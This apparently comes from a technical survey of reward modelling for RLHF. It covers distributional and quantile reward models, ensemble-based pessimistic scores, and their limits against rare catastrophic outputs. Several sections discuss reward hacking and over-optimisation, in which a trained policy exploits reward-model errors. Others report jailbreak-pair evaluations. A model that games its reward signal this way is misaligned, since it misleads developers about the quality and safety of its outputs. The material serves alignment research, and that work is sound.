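They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, into several reward models. The categorical version had ten score levels. They tested the models on 187 pairs of replies from ChatGPT and Claude, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons that the reward model ranked as people did.

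| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
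| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model ranked the harmful reply higher in 60 pairs when using mean scores and in 25 when using the 0.01 quantile. Its helpfulness accuracy was the same either way, two points below the single-score model's. One prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the harmful reply's low quantile was below the refusal's.

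The drop in $r^2$ on the combined labels showed the mixture of criteria, even though neither model was given the hidden criterion. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined set. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two models' values differ so much on the same data that $r^2$ is more useful for comparing datasets with one type of model than as an absolute measure.

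The experiment favoured the method because about half of the labels judged harm, whereas only one labeller in a hundred might object to a rare catastrophic output. The researchers also scored existing replies and did not train a policy, which would have searched for new outputs that score well even at the low end of the predicted range. The model trained only on harmlessness labels made just seven mistakes on the jailbreak pairs, though it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. If developers know which criterion each label used, they can train a separate score for each criterion. The distributional method is mainly useful when nobody recorded the criteria.

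### Learning quantiles from ratings

When annotators rate each output on a scale, a model can learn the quantiles directly. For a rating $u$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the quantile-regression loss is

$$\ell_\tau(u,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(u-q) & \text{if } u \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-u) & \text{if } u < q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.05$, a prediction that is too high adds 19 times as much loss as one that is too low by the same amount. The loss is therefore smallest when 5% of ratings fall below the prediction.

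*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) fitted 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of how reward models rank answers, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one value per attribute. On the safety questions, however, it scored lower than ArmoRM, 91.1 against 92.2.

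To make low scores count for more in training, Dorka replaced the average score with a concave utility:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right]$$

Larger values of $\lambda$ put more weight on bad outcomes. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of scoring 0 and otherwise scores 1, so its mean is 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, it is worth as much as a guaranteed score of 0.84. With $\lambda = 10$, it is worth as much as a guaranteed score of 0.23.

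Dorka trained one policy on this utility and another on the mean. The first policy scored higher at the 5% to 25% quantiles and had about the same mean. But Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the experiment shows that a policy can optimise the utility, not that people would find fewer of its answers terrible.

Two features of the design make it less suitable for detecting catastrophic outputs. Its lowest quantile is 5%, so it could miss an objection from one person in fifty. It also combines attributes by averaging their quantiles at each level, which can hide a conflict between them. Suppose everyone rates an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every combined quantile is then 0.5, the same as for an answer that everyone rates 0.5 on both.

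### Whether the predicted spread is real

The same comparison data often fits several different spreads equally well. Suppose a risky reply beats a safe one 60% of the time, and the safe reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The risky reply could have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 5, since both fit the 60%. The safe reply's 0.01 quantile is about −2.3, while the risky reply's is about −2.0 in the first case and −10.3 in the second, so the risky reply ranks higher by this measure in the first case and lower in the second. Only comparisons with other outputs could determine which reply should rank higher, and most outputs in preference datasets appear in just one comparison.

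Even unlimited comparisons can't determine the scale of the scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted win rates unchanged. The order of the quantiles also stays the same, but the gaps between them change, and the strength of policy training depends on those gaps.

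Their solution is to add two coarse labels for each output, which say whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 90% of people call an answer acceptable and 80% call it good, its scores have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 2.3. If 98% call another answer acceptable but only 50% call it good, its scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first answer has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −2.4, compared with −0.1 for the second.

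In the experiments, ranking several sampled answers by lower quantiles led to better choices. During policy training, the normal-distribution model without the extra labels soon deteriorated as the policy exploited its errors, while the models with those labels stayed stable. Both tests used a larger reward model to score general quality, so they provide little evidence about severe harm. The extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, not from people. If that model or judge misses a fatal dose in an answer, the answer gets a "good" label.

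*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar labels with a categorical model. The model takes the probabilities a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9, and extra training concentrates them on 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. This reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. But the loss keeps pushing the losing answer in each comparison towards 1, whether it is clumsy or catastrophic.

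The assumed shape of the distribution matters too. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which several people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and for 28% they formed separate clusters, which a normal distribution cannot represent. Their model generates scores by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, as image generators do, so the samples can form a distribution of any shape. The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both high and low human ratings, but also for 38% of the responses on which people agreed to within a point, so a predicted split is only weak evidence of a real one.

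Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score. When the model had to choose the least harmful of three replies, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.8%. The penalty is mild compared with using a 0.01 quantile, which lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution. Annotators may also disagree too little about harm for the penalty to make much difference. In MultiPref, another dataset they examined, annotators were unanimous on 87% of the harmlessness judgements.

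### Keeping each point of view whole

Predicting a separate distribution of scores for each output doesn't show whether the same people object to different outputs. Suppose an AI agent takes two actions, and half of its users lose 10 units of value from each. If the same people lose both times, they lose 20 units each and everyone else loses nothing, but if different people lose each time, everyone loses 10. Each action's distribution is the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that the usual pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's values for different outputs are correlated, and proposes asking people to choose the best of three outputs instead.

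In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which could represent one group's views. They look for Pareto-optimal functions, meaning that no alternative fits some comparisons better without fitting others worse. The method starts with random candidates and puts the comparisons in a random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then filters those by the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. If no remaining candidate agrees with a comparison, all of them stay. Each new random order can select a different candidate. The method then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process.

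On the jailbreak test, the set had a jailbreak rate of 17.6% using its average score and 15.0% using the 10th percentile. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% either way. The categorical model did slightly better at 13.4%, but the difference is only three of the 187 pairs. The set did much better than the categorical model when both used their averages, so its results depend less on choosing a low quantile.

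Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method that assumes everyone shares one reward function and samples many candidates for it that fit the data. Using the 10th percentile of these samples lowered the jailbreak rate only from 28.3% to 27.8%, and cut helpfulness accuracy to 50.4%. The samples differ because the data don't fully determine the shared function, so their spread is a poor measure of how much people disagree.

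The theory behind the Pareto method assumes that every label is correct. In practice, the method can select a candidate because of a wrong label, just as it can because of a real minority view.

### When a low quantile catches harm

Suppose an answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. If one annotator in ten notices, a well-fitted distribution has about 10% of its probability at low scores, and both the 0.01 and 0.05 quantiles fall sharply, but if only one in 500 notices, neither quantile has to change much.

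If no annotator notices that an answer recommends a fatal dose, perhaps because the dose is in an unfamiliar unit, all the labels are favourable. The model then learns a high, narrow distribution whose low quantile is also high, so training on that quantile rewards the fatal answer. If annotators never saw anything similar, the predicted spread is a guess and may be as narrow as the spread for a familiar answer.

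An even lower quantile picks up label noise. If 1% of labels are misclicks, a harmless answer loses 1% of the comparisons it should win, just as it would if one person in a hundred had a serious objection. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from momentary randomness, or from ties that the form did not let people report. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much users differ in the strength of their preferences.

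Asking the same annotators again helps separate lasting disagreement from random choice. In the painkiller example, the pharmacist would object again, but an annotator who had misclicked probably would not repeat the mistake. Suppose half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the covariance between a person's first and second answers is 0.25. If everyone instead chooses at random each time, the covariance is zero. Saravanan and colleagues show that this covariance measures lasting disagreement, and that letting people abstain reveals ties. They have tested their estimators only on synthetic data.

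A low quantile that catches the harm may still not penalise it enough. The ten levels in the 2023 categorical model run from 0 to 1, so two outputs' scores can differ by at most 1. Even if the model gave a catastrophic output the lowest score, making that output's odds a million times smaller at the optimum would require a KL penalty with β of about 0.07.

### The cost of rejecting controversial answers

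Most disagreements have little to do with danger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of these disagreements that they examined by hand, length was a factor in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while a choice between complying and refusing was a factor in only about 5%. Factual and other errors were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively, and these are the cases where a dissenter is most likely to have noticed something important.

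Distributional models were better than single-score models at distinguishing pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. But a policy trained on a low quantile of overall quality would mostly learn to avoid answers that some people find too long, too technical or badly formatted. It might also refuse more often, or give bland answers to questions on which any clear position offends someone. The unchanged helpfulness accuracy in the 2023 experiment does not rule out these effects, because the test measured only how often the model matched one label per pair, not how it treated answers that divide people.

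A low quantile can also harm the minority it is meant to protect. In the earlier example about college admissions, information about Pell Grants lowers an answer's value by 1 unit for each high-income student and raises it by 100 for each low-income student. If an answer without the information scores 0 for everyone, the worst score for an answer with it is −1, so a low quantile favours leaving the information out. But we could equally give low-income students a score of −100 without the information and 0 with it, and keep the other scores the same. The worst score without the information is then −100, so the low quantile favours including it. Each student's gain or loss from the information is the same under both scorings, and so is every comparison between the answers. Absolute labels could settle which scoring to use if low-income students were among the annotators and marked the answer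 without the information as unacceptable.

Developers could avoid many needless rejections by applying the low quantile only to ratings of harm, where people disagree less. But that agreement also limits the benefit, because the low quantile is close to the average when annotators all agree, even if they have all missed the same danger.

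## Lowering the score where the reward model lacks data

When a reward model lacks relevant data, its score is partly a guess, and so is any range of opinions it predicts. Developers can estimate how uncertain the score is and lower it accordingly. Training on this pessimistic score steers the policy away from outputs that the reward model cannot score reliably.

### Estimating model ignorance

The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models that developers train separately on the same kind of data. Larger differences between their scores for an output indicate that the models lack data on outputs like it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which sets the final layer's starting values and the order of the training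 data.

Raw scores from different ensemble members are not directly comparable, because training on comparisons between answers leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary. One member might score two answers 5 and 2, while another scores them 1 and −2. Both put the first answer ahead by 3, but their scores for each answer differ by 4. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, therefore adds a term to the loss that centres the scores on zero, so that these offsets are not mistaken for uncertainty.

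Several full reward models also take a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. To use less of both, the members of an ensemble can share one language model, with each adding only its own small output network or its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model. Another option is to run a single model several times, with random parts of its internal state switched off each time (dropout).

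A Bayesian linear head needs only one run. The language model turns the prompt and output into a list of numerical features $z$, and the last layer computes the score as $\theta^\top z$. Instead of keeping only the best-fitting weights $\theta$, the method estimates a normal distribution over all the weights that fit reasonably well. The standard deviation of the score is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top$$

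where $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two outputs in comparison $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that comparison, and $\lambda$ reflects how small the weights in $\theta$ were expected to be before training. Suppose $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ are 1, and an output has one unit of a single feature. If that feature differed by 1 in 9,999 comparisons and no other feature differed in them, the standard deviation is 0.01. If the feature never differed, it is 1.

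In the full formula, $w_i$ is about 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.01 for a pair whose winner the model predicts with 99% confidence. *RewardUQ* sets all the weights to 1 to save computation. This overstates how much a one-sided comparison, such as a good answer against a catastrophic one, reveals about the size of the score gap.

A third approach measures how far an output is from familiar ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. At test time, a large prediction error suggests that the answer is unusual. The predictor should not be too accurate, because a larger network that reproduced the internal state better was worse at detecting unusual answers. The researchers attribute this to the larger network also predicting the internal state well for unfamiliar answers.

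Reward models in an ensemble do not always disagree more about unfamiliar answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three policies and found that the ensemble disagreed most about the one whose answers were closest to the reward models' training data. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat disagreement and unfamiliarity as interchangeable measures.

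### What the RewardUQ comparison found

*RewardUQ* tested four methods: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout and Bayesian linear heads. The starting models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the paper tested LoRA ensembles and dropout, which need more compute, only on models of up to 4 billion. It used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each for training and RewardBench for evaluation.

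Each method gives an output a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two outputs in a pair do not overlap. The study's main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

Bayesian heads performed best in most settings, but ensembles of small output networks beat them after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Bayesian heads and small output networks take their features from a frozen language model, and they did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, which most earlier work had used, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adjust the language model itself.

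Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. The penalty barely lowers a wrong score given with confidence, so a catastrophic output can keep a high score.

The four methods were about equally well calibrated. When a calibrated model predicts an 80% win rate, the wins occur 80% of the time. On average, predictions were less than 10 percentage points off, and the error for the ranges was below one point. However, the researchers chose each method's settings partly by limiting these same errors, which may explain some of the similarity. The error for ranges also counts only win rates that fall outside the range, so very wide ranges do well. Both errors are averages over all comparisons, so they could hide poor calibration on a few severe cases. The study did not train any policies on the resulting scores.

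Some of the miscalibration may come from the labels. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note that the usual loss treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference. They suggest asking AI judges for a probability instead, and training the reward model to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and that probability.

### Deriving the pessimistic score

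Once developers have a distribution of plausible scores for an output, they need to turn it into one number for training. Let $p(r)$ be that distribution, for instance the scores of ten ensemble members with equal weight. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected score as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$, so scores that the reward model considers implausible are expensive to use. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

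$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution takes the same steps as the proof of the optimal policy in the first section. Define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $r = -\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)} - \beta\log C$. Putting this into the adversary's total turns it into

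$$-\beta\log C + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The adversary has no influence on the first term. The second is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q^*$. The best move is therefore $Q^*$, which shifts probability towards low scores, and the pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

It is never higher than the mean, and equals the mean only if there is no uncertainty.

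Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ here as in the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two need not be equal. When they are equal, training on member $i$ alone would multiply an output's probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$, before rescaling. Training on the pessimistic score multiplies it by the harmonic mean of these factors. A harmonic mean is small if even one factor is tiny, so a strongly negative score from one member can keep an output rare.

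Uncertainty alone doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a score by averaging over the uncertainty without an adversary, and the result, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, is higher than the mean. The case for pessimism is that policy training selects for high scores, so it tends to find outputs that the reward model has overrated.

### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

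Coste and colleagues had already compared three simpler ways to combine an ensemble: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show how each relates to the pessimistic score. For large $\beta$, the score can be expanded as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\kappa_3$ the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative if the distribution has a long tail of low scores. As $\beta$ grows, every term after the first disappears and only the mean is left. The adversary can no longer afford to change anything.

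As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty on changes vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. If $m$ of $K$ members share that lowest score $r_{\min}$, the pessimistic score is close to $r_{\min} + \beta\log(K/m)$, which approaches $r_{\min}$.

Stopping the expansion after the variance term gives the third rule, with a multiplier of $1/(2\beta)$. This is exact for a normal distribution, because all the later terms are zero. Coste and colleagues tuned the multiplier and found that 0.5, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, worked best when choosing among sampled answers.

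### A worked example

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a suspect reply +2 and the other two score it −6. All ten score a safe reply 0. The suspect reply's mean is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-6) = 0.4$$

so averaging picks the suspect reply. At $\beta = 1$, its pessimistic score is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{6}\big) = -\log 80.8 \approx -4.4$$

and the safe reply wins. Here the adversary moves 99.9% of the probability to the two low scores. At $\beta = 10$ it moves only 36% there, and the pessimistic score is about −0.2, which is still below the safe reply's 0. Above a $\beta$ of about 14, the suspect reply wins again.

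The variance of the ten scores is 10.24, which gives the following results for the suspect reply:

| Rule | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest score | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −9.8 | −4.7 | −0.1 |
| Pessimistic score | −5.2 | −4.4 | −0.2 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the variance formula gives −9.8, although no member scored the reply below −6. The result is below −6 for any $\beta$ below 0.8. This happens because the formula assumes the scores are normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no lower limit. That assumption is wrong when the scores form two separate clusters. At $\beta = 10$, the formula's result is slightly too high because it leaves out the term for the long tail of low scores.

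Rejecting a reply in a ranking also doesn't guarantee that training will make it much less likely. If the KL penalty uses the same $\beta$, training to the optimum at $\beta = 1$ divides the suspect reply's odds relative to the safe one by about 81, but at $\beta = 10$ it reduces them by only about 2%.

### Why small ensembles are a problem

The example assumes that the ensemble includes members that score the suspect reply low. If a fifth of all equally plausible reward models would score the reply −6, an ensemble of five includes none of them about a third of the time, and then it scores the reply +2 with no penalty. If only one plausible model in a hundred would score the reply that low, an ensemble of ten includes no such model 90% of the time.

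For this reason, as Hahami and colleagues show, the formula gives scores that are too high on average for a small ensemble. They recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. But the variance is hard to estimate too. With five members, its typical error is about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed. The variance formula is also least accurate when a few members score an output very low and the rest don't penalize it, so it is a poor choice for a catastrophic output that gets such scores.

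### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, for N up to 12,500.

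Ensembles improved the final quality of the selected answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the lowest-score and variance rules did not.

In policy training with PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (strength 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger, which noticeably reduced quality.

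*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They again did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some forms of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, remained even then because all the members made similar errors.

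### Pessimistic best-of-N selection

Yu and colleagues subtract a multiple of their predictor's error from the reward model's score and select the answer with the highest adjusted score. They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers. The table shows the share of selected answers that were correct at N = 512.

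| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% accuracy at a smaller N before its accuracy fell. With the penalty, accuracy stayed close to its peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model lowered accuracy.

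The penalty may work partly by detecting unusual formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution also ignored the required answer format, which most of the familiar answers followed. Detecting unusual formatting helps with school mathematics but would not catch a neatly formatted answer that recommends a fatal dose. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but did not test it.

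*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) reports much smaller gains. Its reward model has a linear head and also estimates how reliable different annotators are. The pessimistic rule selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a multiple of its standard error. A separate, larger reward model then judges the selected answer. At N = 128, the pessimistic rule scored 249.7 and ordinary selection 244.3. Across four versions of best-of-N and five values of N, pessimism did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. It did not stop over-optimisation, since the pessimistic rule's score fell from 299.8 at N = 40 to 249.7 at N = 128.

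### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate score to lower, but each trained policy implies one, equal to $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of policies, each on a separate subset of the comparisons, and take the lowest implied score for every output.

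Apart from a correction for the constants, the combined policy gives each output a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it. If three members assign an answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0001, its weight before rescaling is 0.0001. To sample from the combined policy, the method draws an answer from one member and is less likely to accept it the more the other members disagree. It repeats this until it accepts an answer. Prompts on which the members disagree take more attempts. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model that runs out of attempts could reply that it does not know.

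The amount of data needed provably depends on how well the comparisons cover a good policy's answers, not on whether they cover every possible answer. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, with a separate adjustable probability for each, which is far from how language models work. The main experiments also used a faster approximation that combines the ensemble members one token at a time.

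In those experiments, judges preferred the combined Llama policy's answers to the initial model's answers 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three members were enough to prevent over-optimisation. Adding more worsened the results for two of the models, because each member had less data to learn from.

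These tests measured general quality, not rare harms. If the data is split among the members and only one comparison involves a certain catastrophic output, only one member trains on it. Taking the minimum score preserves whatever that member learned, but the member may learn very little from one example.

### Bayesian reward models

Some Bayesian methods try to make the score itself more reliable instead of subtracting a penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as a sum of features multiplied by weights, none of which can be negative. The model treats the features and weights as uncertain, and training pushes most of them towards zero. This is meant to make the score depend on a few features that matter and not on incidental ones such as length.

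With a small Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, the method reached 80.9% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 59.9% for a standard reward model and 58.8% for an ordinary ensemble. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123. But it barely changed the safety accuracy of a much stronger reward model, which went from 92.7% to 92.6%. The method may mainly correct weaknesses that better models and data also correct.

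### When every member is wrong

If all ten members score a fatal dose +2, its pessimistic score is +2 at every value of $\beta$. This can easily happen because the members usually start from the same language model and learn from the same labels, including any mistakes. Pretraining the members separately or training them on different subsets of the data makes them more varied but does not correct an error that is repeated throughout the labels.

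Pessimism also can't recover how severe an outcome is if the labels don't record it. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, which limits the score gap between a good answer and a catastrophic one to 4.6. If one member in ten has learned this gap and the other nine score the two answers equally, training on the pessimistic score at $\beta = 1$ divides the catastrophic answer's odds by about 11. If all ten have learned it, the odds fall by a factor of 99, as they would with a single reward model. If only one member in ten scores the catastrophic answer lower, it would need a gap of about 16 to make the odds a million times smaller.

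### Good answers that look unfamiliar

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the scores of good outputs as well as bad ones. Suppose an original answer's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. At $\beta = 1$ its pessimistic score is 0, so a dull but familiar answer with a certain score of 0.5 ranks above it. Good answers are most at risk where the training data are sparse, such as in less common languages or on rare diseases, and an unhelpful reply in these areas can itself do harm.

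Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original policy's, penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their penalty uses the reward model's internal features, which seems to make it more selective. When they used random features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features.

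Developers can reduce this drawback by collecting more labels on unfamiliar outputs. *RewardUQ* describes work that uses uncertainty to choose which outputs people should compare next. The new labels remove the penalty for unfamiliarity if an answer is good, and replace it with evidence of harm if the answer is catastrophic.

### Catastrophic outputs that look familiar

An answer that recommends 1,500 mg of a painkiller instead of 150 mg differs from a correct one by a single digit. The topic, tone and format are familiar, so a predictor network may reproduce the reward model's internal state almost perfectly. A Bayesian head has the same problem if its features barely change with the extra digit, because two outputs with nearly the same features get nearly the same score and uncertainty. The penalty then lowers both scores by nearly the same amount and leaves the gap between them almost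 unchanged.

Developers can check for this with the held-out test set of severe cases described earlier. For each catastrophic output that the reward model scores too high, they can compare the model's uncertainty about that output with its uncertainty about acceptable answers to the same prompt. If the model is no more uncertain about the catastrophic outputs, a stronger penalty will not help, and the model needs labelled examples of that kind of harm.

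## What the policy does where the score gives no reliable signal

A reward model trained without examples of a certain harm may score a harmful output about the same as an acceptable one, in which case training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If it scores the harmful output higher, training makes that output more common. A pessimistic score helps only if the reward model's uncertainty is greater for the harmful output than for the acceptable one.

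### When the scores are equal

Suppose the reference model answers the parent's question about the painkiller with a fatal dose once in 1,000 replies. All its other replies are acceptable and have the same score. At β = 1, training to the optimum has these effects:

| Score of the fatal reply | Its odds change by a factor of | Its rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 below the others | 1/99 | 1 in 99,000 |
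| Equal to the others | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4.6 above the others | 99 | 1 in 11 |

A reward model learns a gap of 4.6 when annotators mislabel 1% of such pairs. In the second row, changing β makes no difference, because the gap is zero and zero divided by any β is still zero. How often the parent gets a fatal dose then depends entirely on the policy's earlier training.

When two outputs have the same score, training preserves the odds between them, but the fatal reply can still become more common overall. Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies are excellent and score 2, nearly all the rest are mediocre and score 0, and the fatal reply also scores 2. Training at β = 1 makes every reply that scores 2 more common, so the fatal reply's rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 220.

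When outputs score equally, the policy-gradient update also doesn't favour any of them. If updates on other prompts have shifted their odds, only the KL penalty, if the run uses one, pulls those odds back towards the reference model's.

Real scores are rarely exactly equal, and some algorithms magnify small differences. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02 therefore produce the same updates as scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, even if the small differences are only noise.

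### How low variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what happens when scores are nearly flat. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores of one policy's outputs for one prompt. It is also half the average squared score gap between two randomly sampled outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

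When this variance is low, the gradient is small. The higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. A variance a thousand times lower makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

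The theorem implies that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy very slowly, if it gives all the likely outputs nearly the same score. To test this, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the measure of true quality. They created a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, this model had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, though they ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own outputs correctly.

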